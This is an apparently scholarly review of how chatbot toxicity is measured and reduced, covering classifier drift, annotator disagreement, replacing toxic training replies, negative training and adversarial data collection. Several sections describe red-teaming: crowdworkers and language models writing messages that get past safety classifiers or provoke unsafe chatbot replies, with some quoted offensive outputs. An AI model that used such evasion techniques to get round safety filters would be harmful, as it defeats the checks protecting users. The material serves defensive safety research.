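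The scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, and it did not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the unchanged text of *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (given as 49% in the paper).

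Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs from HELM, a public benchmark that had tested 37 language models on these prompts. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of the models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method of reducing toxicity published only months earlier, from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and compared it with older published figures could therefore have reported a large improvement that came entirely from changes in the API. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs and the date of scoring, and to rescore older outputs before comparing them.

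### Disagreement among people

Human judges avoid some of these problems, but they often disagree. Simple agreement exaggerates their consistency when toxic replies are rare. Two judges who each labelled a random 5% of replies as toxic would agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The two random judges would have an alpha of about 0. Baheti and colleagues' crowdworkers had an alpha of only 0.22 when judging whether a reply agreed with an earlier comment. The three authors who labelled texts for Si and colleagues scored 0.63 on a similar measure, Fleiss's kappa. Their task was simpler, and colleagues who have discussed toxicity for months probably share a definition of it, unlike strangers.

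Most studies use three to five judges per conversation, too few to tell a careless judge from one who sincerely disagrees. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the last reply in each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They recruited similar numbers from different ethnic and age groups, and discarded the work of 19 people who had rushed or given every conversation the same label, leaving 104 judgements per conversation.

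About 60% of the judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A safety specialist also labelled every conversation, and five others checked the label. The specialists' label differed from the majority view in 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the specialists considered the reply unsafe and the majority did not. A company that used specialists would report a much higher rate of unsafe replies than one that used a crowd. The questions also covered misinformation and political opinions, so the gap might be smaller for toxicity alone.

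Agreement also varied with the judges' ethnic background, though the differences are hard to interpret. Latino judges agreed with each other the most on one measure, and white judges did on two others. Aroyo and colleagues caution that disagreement can reflect mistakes or a badly designed task as well as sincere beliefs.

When few judges rate a borderline reply, its label depends heavily on which judges are assigned. If 40% of people would object to a reply, a majority of three randomly chosen judges will object 35% of the time. Xu and colleagues captured some of this disagreement by asking judges to estimate how many people would find a reply unsafe. DialoGPT and BlenderBot had similar OK rates under provocation, but BlenderBot's unacceptable replies tended to be milder. The judges thought that most people would object to 12.2% of BlenderBot's replies, compared with 22.8% of DialoGPT's.

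Judgements also depend on how much of the conversation the judges read. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) examined tweets labelled twice by the same group of people, who first saw each tweet on its own and three months later saw it with up to five earlier tweets. The label changed for 12% of the tweets, and 81% of the changes were from toxic to non-toxic, often because the swearing turned out to be friendly emphasis.

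One author then reviewed all 1,070 changes and concluded that the earlier tweets had been needed in only 55% of them. The rest came from mistakes in one of the two rounds or involved tweets that were unclear with or without context. This one person's judgments suggest that context matters for perhaps one tweet in fifteen.

That proportion may be higher for chatbots, which tend to agree with offensive remarks. Perspective API scores a text without its context, so it cannot detect when "I think so" endorses a racist claim. Rates based on its scores probably understate this kind of toxicity.

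### Grading a chatbot with the classifier that shaped it

A classifier's failure to detect some kinds of toxic reply does the most harm when developers use it both to choose training examples and to grade the result. Suppose that 7% of a chatbot's replies are insults and another 3% politely agree with hateful remarks, and that the classifier detects only the insults. The developers use the classifier to find toxic replies in the training data and replace them. The chatbot stops insulting people but still agrees with hateful remarks. If the developers then grade it with the same classifier, they will report that no toxic replies remain.

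Xu and colleagues recommend human judges for two-stage systems, in which a classifier checks the finished chatbot's messages, because such a system appears perfect if the same classifier grades it. If a different classifier grades it, the result depends largely on how similar the two are. They consider automatic grading reasonable for chatbots that run without a classifier.

That exception is too broad for data augmentation. A chatbot trained on examples that a classifier selected has also been trained on the classifier's mistakes, even if the classifier no longer runs alongside it. Grading the chatbot with a second classifier does not necessarily help. Si and colleagues found that Perspective API and an open classifier called ToxicBert agreed on 96% of texts, though both had low precision, so using one for training and the other for grading would be little better than using the same one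 for both.

Hartmann and colleagues say the problem extends to the whole field. Researchers have used Perspective API's scores to filter pretraining text, to label data for training classifiers, and to grade the resulting models. The final grading can therefore count the API's earlier errors as correct, including those caused by its bias against some dialects and identity terms. Researchers were still using the API to grade remedies in 2026. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare GPT-2 with a less toxic version, while acknowledging that the API detects implicit toxicity imperfectly.

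### Ordinary and provoked conversations

The choice of test conversations can affect the count as much as the choice of judge. Xu and colleagues tested five untreated models on small talk, on Reddit conversations and on their 180 provoked conversations. A classifier judged the replies in the first two sets, and people judged those in the third.

| Model | Flagged on small talk | Flagged on Reddit | OK rate under provocation |
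|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 1.8% | 10.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-2 | 2.4% | 8.0% | 59.4% |
| DialoGPT | 4.4% | 21.4% | 52.8% |
| DialoGPT, replies of at least 20 tokens | 7.9% | 10.0% | 61.7% |
| Model pretrained on Reddit | 8.1% | 19.3% | 57.2% |

BlenderBot went from safest of the five on small talk to second worst under provocation, while DialoGPT with longer replies went from second worst to best. With 180 conversations, each OK rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the exact order in the last column is unreliable, but BlenderBot's large advantage on small talk clearly did not carry over.

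Because both the judges and the contexts differed, we cannot tell from this table alone which was responsible. The counts by Si and colleagues are easier to interpret because Perspective API was the only judge. On 4chan comments, the small BlenderBot gave more toxic replies than TwitterBot, at 8.4% against 7.0%. On all four Reddit forums, TwitterBot gave more, for example 3.6% against 2.0% on the politics forum. Which chatbot looked safer therefore depended on the source of the messages, even without deliberate provocation.

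Ordinary conversations give a better idea of how often most users will receive a toxic reply, while provoked ones indicate what a hostile user could get a chatbot to say. The rate of toxic replies in one kind of conversation can't be calculated from the rate in the other.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count replies or conversations. If each chatbot reply had an independent 1% chance of being toxic, about 7% of conversations with seven chatbot replies would contain at least one toxic reply. In practice the chances are not independent, because hostile conversations tend to get worse as they continue.

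### Language models as judges

Many newer studies use a language model to judge replies. Some give written instructions to a general assistant, as Guey and colleagues did in their study of abusive users. Others use a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify messages or whole conversations as safe or unsafe. These models can process the context, so in principle they can detect when a reply agrees with a hateful remark.

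Researchers who use guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma define unsafe content in a written policy. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement over a fixed score, but warn that it leaves the definition to whoever writes the policy. Two studies can therefore use the same guard model and measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish the instructions and settings of any model they use as a judge.

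Guard models vary widely in accuracy on long conversations. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, fine-tuned three of them on full conversations and tested them on about 2,000 conversations in which a user tried to obtain harmful content. One detected 99.0% of the attempts, another 75.1% and the third 54.9%. A study that used the third model as its only judge could miss nearly half of the failures. Detection rates don't measure false alarms, since a model that flagged every conversation would detect every attempt.

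*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) directly compares language models' judgements with people's. For some conversations in its test set, the models' verdict was the only evidence that the assistant had behaved unsafely. Two people read these conversations without knowing the automatic results, and both confirmed the verdict in only 41.9% of cases. Requiring both to agree is a strict standard, and the conversations concerned harmful requests, not insults, but the result is still a good reason to have people check a sample of any model's judgements.

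Comparisons between languages are even less reliable. Perspective API covers 18 languages, but Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, a chatbot that used this insult in both languages would count as toxic in English and safe in Hindi. The API can also err in the other direction, as it rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues recommend testing a scorer separately in every language, because an average across languages can hide poor performance in smaller languages.

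The API's closure makes its older results impossible to reproduce. According to Perspective API's closing notice, Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but recommend using them only for historical comparison. They also warn that OpenAI's free moderation service could cause the same problem because the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. An open classifier with a fixed version avoids this if researchers have kept the original replies and can score the old and new chatbots' replies together.

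## Replacing toxic training replies with safe ones

Xu and colleagues kept the rude messages in the training data and replaced the toxic replies with safe ones, rather than deleting the exchanges. They call this "baking in" safety because the chatbot learns during training what a separate classifier would otherwise enforce while it runs. In their tests, replacement could prevent far more toxic replies than deletion, but fewer than a two-stage system that used the same classifier.

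### The procedure

The method needs a safety classifier during training but not afterwards:

1. Run the classifier over every training pair, checking both the last message in the context and the reply.
2. If it flags either of them, put a safe reply in place of the original one. Leave the context unchanged.
3. Choose a weight, which sets how often training draws a replaced pair rather than an untouched one. Without it, replaced pairs could dominate a very toxic corpus.
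4. Train the chatbot on the mixture with the usual next-token loss.
5. Release the chatbot without the classifier.

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of safe reply. The bland reply was always "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", followed by thanks for sharing. The non sequitur suggested a new topic, drawn at random from 1,087 considered safe. In one example, somebody says "I hate everyone" and asks if that is acceptable. A suggestion to talk about Party City, an American chain of shops, replaces the original reply, "I accept that I hate you too."

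The rule is crude. When the message is toxic, the rule replaces even a good answer, such as an objection, and objections are already scarce in Reddit data. When only the reply is toxic, the chatbot learns to change the subject after a harmless message. If a subject often attracts rude replies on Reddit, the chatbot may learn to avoid it altogether.

### Deletion compared with replacement

Xu and colleagues first tested replacement on the same kind of 400-million-parameter model they had used to compare two forms of deletion. They replaced the reply with a non sequitur in only half of the flagged pairs and discarded the other half, so that non sequiturs wouldn't take up too much of the training. Flagged pairs made up 30% of the data, so about 15 of every 100 original pairs got a non sequitur and 70 stayed the same. Non sequiturs were then roughly 18% of the replies in the new training set.

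They measured toxicity on Reddit conversations, using an older classifier from the same laboratory. On polite small talk they measured F1, the word overlap between the chatbot's reply and the one a person gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the words in the chatbot's reply that also occur in the human reply, and R is the share of the words in the human reply that also occur in the chatbot's. Even good chatbots score low, because most messages have many suitable replies.

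| Treatment of the pretraining data | Flagged replies | F1 | Flagged after polite fine-tuning | F1 after polite fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 0.153 | not reported | not reported |
| Toxic authors removed | 11.1% | 0.157 | 6.4% | 0.184 |
| Toxic exchanges removed | 5.8% | 0.154 | 6.8% | 0.185 |
| Toxic replies replaced | 0.05% | 0.072 | 13.2% | 0.187 |

Before fine-tuning, the model trained with replacement gave toxic replies only 0.05% of the time, or once in 2,000 replies. But its F1 fell by half because it kept changing the subject in polite conversation too.

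Beam search probably made this worse. It favours stock sentences because ordinary replies divide their probability among many wordings. For example, if the model gives non sequiturs a total probability of only 5% after a polite message, split evenly among the 1,087 versions, each has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. An ordinary reply of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 1 in a million. Beam search would choose the non sequitur even though ordinary replies hold 95% of the probability. This would also explain why perplexity, which doesn't depend on beam search, rose only from 17.3 to 18.2.

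Fine-tuning on polite conversations restored F1 but raised the rate of flagged replies to 13.2%, about twice the rate for deletion. The conversations contained no non sequiturs, so fine-tuning pushed the model toward making non sequiturs less likely. The conversations also contained very little abuse, so hardly any examples taught the model to keep changing the subject when someone was rude.

That explains why the protection disappeared, but not why the model ended up worse than the models trained on filtered data. Xu and colleagues do not discuss this. The model may have become better at agreeing with toxic messages because it had read them during pretraining. Only 0.5% of its replies contained a listed offensive word, so most of the flagged replies were not plain swearing.

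The remedy was to include non sequiturs in the fine-tuning data too. The rate of flagged replies fell to 6.1% at a weight of 1 and to 0.2% at a weight of 3. At the higher weight, replacement was much safer than deletion and had the same word overlap (an F1 of 0.186). But the protection depended on the last stage of training, so a developer who downloads such a chatbot and fine-tunes it on other polite conversations could remove the protection by accident.

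### How many non sequiturs the chatbot needs

For the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, Xu and colleagues mostly skipped the expensive pretraining and added the replaced pairs in a further round of fine-tuning. They varied the weight and measured the results automatically:

| Weight of replaced pairs | Flagged replies on Reddit conversations | Non sequiturs on Reddit conversations | Non sequiturs in small talk | F1 in small talk |
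|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | 10.0% | none | none | 0.182 |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.186 |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 12.6% | 0% | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% | 0.1% | 0.187 |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% | 0.2% | 0.186 |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% | 0.2% | 0.187 |

The highest weight looks best in the first and last columns of figures, with toxicity down 91% and no loss in F1, and Xu and colleagues chose it for their human tests. However, F1 was measured on small talk, where this chatbot almost never changed the subject. The score therefore does not reflect the chatbot's behavior in Reddit conversations, where it changed the subject two times out of three.

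Most of those changes of subject were unnecessary by the classifier's standard. Ordinary BlenderBot gave a flagged reply in 10.0% of the Reddit conversations, so at least 56 of the 66 percentage points were changes of subject that replaced replies the classifier would have accepted. Some still made sense because the user's message was toxic. But the training rule would have replaced only about 30% of Reddit replies, so the chatbot changed the subject about twice as often as the rule required.

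Higher weights also added more non sequiturs for each flagged reply they prevented. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 added about seven, and raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 added about 15.

The bland reply involved a similar trade-off. At a weight of 0.2, the chatbot used it in 45.8% of Reddit conversations and 2.2% of its replies were flagged, close to the figures for non sequiturs at a weight of 1.0. The content of the replacement made little difference to the automatic toxicity score, which depended much more on how often the chatbot used the replacement.

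### The same classifier in training or at run time

The fairest test of the method uses the same classifier to choose which training replies to replace and to check messages in a two-stage system that also answers with non sequiturs. Xu and colleagues did this with their ordinary safety classifier and with a semi-supervised version, which had also learned from Reddit and chat messages labelled by an earlier classifier. People judged the replies to the 180 provoked conversations, which came in equal numbers from attacks on six chatbots. Two of the chatbots had been trained with replaced replies and two were two-stage systems, so the test did not single out either approach.

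| Chatbot | Non sequiturs on Reddit conversations | OK rate under provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | none | 55.0% |
| Replies replaced in fine-tuning, ordinary classifier | 66.1% | 75.6% |
| Replies replaced in fine-tuning, semi-supervised classifier | 53.2% | 78.3% |
| Replies replaced from pretraining onwards | 97.2% | 68.3% |
| Two-stage system, ordinary classifier | not reported | 87.2% |
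| Two-stage system, semi-supervised classifier | not reported | 83.9% |

With the ordinary classifier, replacement cut unacceptable replies from 45.0% to 24.4%, and the two-stage system cut them to 12.8%. The difference between the two methods, 21 of 180 conversations, is unlikely to be due to chance. With the semi-supervised classifier, they differed by only ten conversations, which could be due to chance. A two-stage system whose classifier had learned from provoked conversations did best, with 5.6% of replies unacceptable.

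The two-stage system may do better partly because its classifier reads the finished reply before the user does. A chatbot trained on replaced replies has to predict from the context alone whether an ordinary reply would be toxic, because a non sequitur has to start with the first word. That is easy after an insult but hard after an innocent-sounding question about a sensitive subject, the kind of question that the instructions suggested crowdworkers ask.

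The chatbot trained with replacement from pretraining onwards shows that the automatic score can be a poor measure of safety. It changed the subject in nearly every Reddit conversation, and only 0.1% of its replies there were flagged, yet people found almost a third of its replies to provocation unacceptable. It had learned to avoid conversations like those on Reddit, but the provoked conversations were different enough that it did not reliably avoid them.

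Plain abuse was much easier to handle. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the study, adds a test with 180 examples from a collection of toxic Wikipedia comments, which nobody had written to trick a chatbot. Standard models gave acceptable replies to between 54.4% and 68.3% of them. Two-stage systems reached 97.8% to 98.3%, and the chatbot trained on replaced replies did best. Replacement therefore seems to work well against ordinary rudeness but only partly against people who try to get around it.

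### Bland replies and changes of subject

Xu and colleagues asked judges which chatbot they would rather talk to at length. The judges preferred ordinary BlenderBot to the version trained on bland replies by 60% to 40%, a statistically significant difference. They preferred it to the version trained on non sequiturs by 54% to 46%, which was not significant. The researchers suggest that non sequiturs are more engaging than bland replies because they start a new conversation.

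This explanation is doubtful, because the chatbot trained on non sequiturs used none in the conversations that the judges read. The users were making friendly small talk and gave it no reason to. The result still suggests that the extra training did little harm to ordinary conversation, but it doesn't show how people feel when a chatbot answers them with a non sequitur, such as an offer to discuss paddleboarding.

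The two-stage system with the ordinary classifier gives slightly better evidence. It changed the subject in 2.6% of its replies in these conversations and lost by 45% to 55%, again not a significant difference. People may tolerate an occasional odd change of subject, but nobody in this study rated how engaging a chatbot is if it changes the subject two times out of three.

### Penalising bad replies instead

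Another approach keeps the toxic reply in the training data but trains the model to make it less probable. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, describe this as teaching a model to "not do the wrong thing", where ordinary training teaches it to "do the right thing". They wrote a list of 500 malicious replies, such as "you are stupid". For each one, a search algorithm looked for a message that would make the model give that reply a high probability. If it found one, they adjusted the model's parameters θ in two steps:

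θ ← θ − α ∇ log p(bad reply | message found)

θ ← θ + α λ ∇ log p(normal reply | normal message)

The first step lowers the probability of the bad reply, and the second preserves normal conversation. α is the step size, and λ, set to 0.1 or 1, is the weight of the normal example. The two steps were repeated until the bad reply was no longer too probable.

He and Glass tested the method on small models trained on technical support chats, telephone conversations and film subtitles. On a separate list of similar malicious replies, the share that the search could still trigger fell from 12.6% to 2% for the support chats, from 27.6% to 13.4% for the telephone conversations and from 36.6% to 12.2% for the subtitles. Adding 2,000 automatic paraphrases of the training list lowered these shares to 0%, 2.6% and 6.0%. Perplexity rose by less than 5% in each case. These rates overstate the danger to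 users, because a reply counted as triggered if the model gave it at least as much probability as a typical human reply. When the models always chose the most probable next word, they produced very few of the malicious replies.

Unlike replacement, negative training does not teach the model what to say instead of a toxic reply, so the probability it takes from one bad reply can go to another. It can also penalise harmless words. Because "you" and "are" occur in so many insults, the model began to avoid them in normal conversation, until He and Glass exempted the most common words from the penalty. After that, only "hate" was penalised in "I hate you".

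Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, partly address the missing alternative. For every token of a bad reply, their method samples another token from those the model currently finds most probable, and adds this loss:

L = log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alt))

The s values are the model's raw scores for the bad token and the alternative. If the bad token scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 0.13, so training pushes the bad token below its competitors. A classifier then labels the new model's replies, and training repeats with those replies added to the data. Adolphs and colleagues report that this method avoided toxic replies better than several earlier ones, including simpler forms of negative training. But the alternative comes from the model, so it may be no less toxic than the token it replaces.

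### What later systems kept

Facebook used a variation of this idea in BlenderBot 2, released in July 2021. According to *BlenderBot 2.0*, a page from the company's dialogue research platform, ParlAI, the developers trained the model to add a warning marker to the end of any unsafe reply. Other software could then substitute a safe one. This lets the model classify a reply after completing it, which a chatbot trained on non sequiturs cannot do. But anyone running the chatbot can ignore the marker, so this method loses the main advantage of replacing toxic training replies.

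BlenderBot 2 was much safer than its predecessor in automatic tests. At least one detection tool flagged 2.2% of its replies to openly offensive messages, down from 28.3%, and 5.0% of its replies to deliberately provocative ones, down from 23.3%. ParlAI still advised using a separate safety layer. According to Engadget's *Facebook’s BlenderBot chat AI no longer has the mental capacity of a goldfish*, developer Kurt Shuster said the system used both approaches.

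Facebook AI's announcement, *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), credits the company's safety methods with 90% fewer offensive replies by an automatic count and 74.5% more safe replies in conversations with people. The 90% matches the fall from 10.0% to 0.9% with replacement on Reddit conversations. But in the human test, replacement raised the OK rate by only 37%, from 55.0% to 75.6%, about half the announced improvement. The 74.5% is close to the results of the best two-stage systems, so the two figures in the announcement seem to come from different methods.

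A year later, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) dropped the method in *BlenderBot 3*. They chose a separate classifier because their evaluations had found it safer and no less engaging. The system changed the subject whenever its classifier or a word list flagged either the user's message or its own reply. The developers also trained the system on *SaFeRDialogues* (2021), a set of conversations in which a speaker responds gracefully after being told that a remark was offensive.

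The classifier did not prevent every failure. Users marked 0.16% of the largest version's messages (about 15 of 9,197) as rude or inappropriate. The true number was probably higher, since users rated only a small share of the messages. Within days of the launch, Meyer described the chatbot as "occasionally anti-Semitic" in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (2022). Meta AI replied in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that public demonstrations are necessary for building robust systems.

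Users were far ruder than the chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be bad and attributed 42% of those to rudeness or inappropriate content, or about 13% of all the user messages they judged. If the classifier had agreed with them, the chatbot would have changed the subject after roughly one user message in eight, however good its own answer was.

Researchers have since used the same approach in pretraining, keeping a toxic context and changing what follows. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study that shares two authors with the original work, split web text into a beginning and a continuation of 128 tokens. A language model rewrote unsafe continuations and left safe ones unchanged. The rewritten passages kept about 63% of the original tokens, whereas a stock reply is unrelated to the text it replaces.

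Tan and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The average safety score on five sets of tests, judged by another language model, was 85.2 after training with the original continuations and 96.7 with the rewritten ones. In a separate experiment, they further trained an existing model that scored 76.9. A corpus with stricter safety and quality filtering left its score at 77.0, while rewritten continuations raised it to about 85. The two sets of text also differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the earlier comparison between deletion and replacement.

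Rewriting alone did not improve the quality of text from models trained from scratch. With rewriting, a judge preferred their continuations of ordinary text to those of a fully trained model in 1.6% of cases, compared with 1.3% without it. Quality improved only when Tan and colleagues also had a judge compare possible continuations during training and trained the model on the better one.

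## Adding conversations in which people provoke the chatbot

Replacing toxic replies only partly protected BlenderBot against people who set out to provoke it. Reddit threads and friendly small talk contain few examples of someone trying to get a chatbot to say something offensive. Several research groups have therefore collected such attempts as training data, mostly for safety classifiers rather than for the chatbots themselves.

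### Messages written to fool a classifier

Facebook researchers began with single messages. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and asked crowdworkers to fool it. A worker scored a point by writing a message that the classifier marked as safe but the worker considered unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a new acquaintance. The researchers collected 1,000 such messages, retrained the classifier on them, and repeated the process twice. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest version.

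The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. When workers had no classifier to beat, 18.2% of their offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 1.2% in the third round. To get past the classifier, they relied more on negation, figures of speech and facts about the world.

To test whether the provocation itself helped, Dinan and colleagues also trained a classifier on 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. They scored each classifier by its unsafe F1, a percentage that combines precision and recall on unsafe messages in the same way as the word-overlap score.

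| Offensive messages added to the Wikipedia comments | F1 on Wikipedia comments | F1 on ordinary offensive messages | F1 on messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| 3,000 ordinary ones | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| 3,000 written to fool a classifier | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The zero is by design, because workers could submit only messages that the original classifier had missed. The two retrained classifiers were trained on the same number of new examples, so the 26-point difference between them in the last column is good evidence that provocation adds something ordinary data lacks.

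Adding these conversations also made the classifier flag more comments, both toxic and harmless. On Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, so almost three in ten of the comments it flagged were harmless, up from about one in seven. In a two-stage system, such errors would make the chatbot change the subject needlessly.

In another round, workers had to continue a friendly conversation instead of writing a message from scratch. This was easier, and their average score rose to 2.89. In one example, a speaker says they cook occasionally but prefer to read, and the worker replies, "reading the menu doesnt count". A classifier given the earlier messages had an F1 of 66.4 on this data, compared with 59.0 for one given only the last message.

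### Conversations aimed at the chatbot

People wrote all the offensive messages in this data. These messages are useful for detecting rude users, but chatbots tend to fail in other ways, for example by agreeing with a hateful opinion. The user may only have asked a question. A classifier trained on Build it, Break it, Fix it messages and other human writing had an F1 of 85.9 on similar human-written messages but only 60.7 on conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot.

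Xu and colleagues collected such conversations in a dataset called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. In each one, a crowdworker and a chatbot exchanged 14 messages. The worker wrote first and tried to provoke an unsafe reply. After each reply, the worker estimated how many people would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or at least half. Three other people then labelled the messages independently. A chatbot's message counted as unsafe if the original worker had chosen "at least half", or if at least half of everyone who judged it had marked it unsafe. Agreement on whether messages were safe or unsafe was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53.

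Independent labels mattered because the workers were also judging their own success. When the researchers revised the instructions, the odds that a worker would mark a reply as unsafe doubled, after adjusting for experience and for the chatbot used. By the independent judges' labels, the odds rose by only about 21%.

The finished dataset has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive. Chatbots wrote a third of the offensive messages, and roughly a quarter of everything they wrote was unsafe. They replied unsafely to about a third of the offensive messages and to 12.9% of the safe ones. Most of the chatbots already had some protection, and the workers had to find ways around it.

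### What the provoked conversations improved

Xu and colleagues trained a new safety classifier on the data and ran it alongside an unchanged BlenderBot in a two-stage system. The table compares this classifier with three that were not trained on these conversations.

| Classifier | F1 on provoked conversations | F1 on messages written to fool a classifier | OK rate in a two-stage system | Non sequiturs in ordinary conversation |
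|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation classifier from Build it, Break it, Fix it | 48.3 | 51.4 | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| Ordinary classifier | 61.0 | 80.4 | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Semi-supervised classifier | 61.5 | 80.0 | 83.9% | 0.3% |
| Classifier also trained on provoked conversations | 80.8 | 83.9 | 94.4% | 0.3% |

In the 180 test conversations, the system with the ordinary classifier gave 23 unacceptable replies and the system with the new classifier gave 10. The improvement did not come from greater caution, since the new system changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies in ordinary conversation. The system with the semi-supervised classifier changed the subject just as rarely but gave 29 unacceptable replies in the test conversations. Judges had no significant preference between the new system and plain BlenderBot.

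Unlike the old data, the new data came from people provoking the chatbot and let the classifier read several messages. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues trained a version of the classifier on only the last message of each example. A classifier of the same size without the new data scored 60.7, the last-message version 78.3, and the full version 80.8. Reading earlier messages accounts for only 2.5 of the 20 points gained. In a separate check, reading one earlier message gave nearly all of this benefit.

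They conclude that provocation matters most, but the other 17.6 points also include the benefit of training on any chatbot messages, since people had written all the earlier training data. To isolate the effect of provocation, the researchers would have needed an equally large set of unprovoked chatbot conversations. The comparison between the two sets of 3,000 messages in Build it, Break it, Fix it is clearer evidence of that effect.

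The test conversations also came from the same collection as the training data, with the same instructions and many of the same chatbots. The new classifier lost its advantage on data from elsewhere. It scored 83.9 on messages written to fool a classifier, compared with 85.9 for the same-sized classifier without the new data, and 83.3 compared with 84.8 on Wikipedia comments. Workers did not get to attack the finished system, so the 94.4% OK rate measures how it handled provocation designed for other chatbots. People who could probe it directly would probably find more weaknesses.

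Some of the remaining failures involved sensitive subjects rather than insults. When asked if it had a least favourite country, the chatbot answered, "I live in the U.S. and I hate it here." In the longer version of the study, Xu and colleagues added a second classifier that steered the chatbot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex. This raised the OK rate to 96.6%, but non sequiturs in ordinary conversation rose from 0.3% to 4.8%. The improvement amounted to only four fewer bad replies, which could be due to chance, so it does not seem worth the increase in non sequiturs.

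### Provocation written by language models

Paid workers can write only a limited number of conversations. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead had DeepMind's Gopher model write 500,000 questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A classifier trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Only 2.3% of these questions were offensive themselves, compared with 36% of the opening questions that people had written for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

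The model also found failures that the workers had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human collection. One group of replies repeated a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times in Gopher's training text. When the researchers generated whole conversations, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made another more likely.

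Perez and colleagues suggest removing such jokes from the training text and adding examples in which a speaker rejects a question's premise. They tested the chatbot for failures but did not retrain it, so their experiments do not measure how much these changes would help.

In *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the chatbot DialoGPT on provoking messages paired with non sequiturs, mixed with ordinary small talk. To collect the provoking messages, they started with 14,302 from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue that drew unsafe replies at least half the time from each of three chatbots. They then used a language model to write more and kept those that met the same standard, for a total of 122,692.

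One experiment compared 1,200 "hard" messages, which drew unsafe replies at least half the time, with 1,200 easier ones. Each set came with about 11,000 examples of small talk. The table gives the share of DialoGPT's replies that classifiers judged unsafe.

| Messages used in training | Replies to hard test messages | Replies to easier test messages | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 25.0% | 47.5% |
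| 1,200 easier messages | 28.2% | 13.1% | 20.7% |
| 1,200 hard messages | 21.3% | 13.5% | 17.4% |

Adding even the easier messages removed more than half of the unsafe replies. Most of the benefit seems to come from having any examples of how to answer provocation, with a smaller gain from choosing the messages that work best.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The same classifiers that selected the hard messages also graded the replies, and they were right about only 86 of 100 replies that the researchers checked by hand. Classifiers also readily accept non sequiturs. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often DialoGPT changed the subject in ordinary conversation afterwards, or how it handled provocation from another source.

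Newer datasets contain whole synthetic conversations, mostly about dangerous requests rather than insults. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trains models that read both text and images. A second model generates the user's messages and adapts its provocation to the latest replies of the model in training. Training starts with fine-tuning on safe and helpful conversations, followed by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring model rewards better replies. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the safety score rose from 24.7 to 64.9 on long conversations and from 56.2 to 87.9 on single exchanges. The helpfulness score on long conversations rose from 46.5 to 72.4.

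*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports smaller gains from 11,270 synthetic conversations with images. Successful attacks fell by over 10%, while helpfulness improved by at least 13%. Both methods also changed how the model was rewarded, so the conversations do not account for all of the gains. But both improved safety and helpfulness together, which suggests that training on provocative conversations need not make a model evasive.

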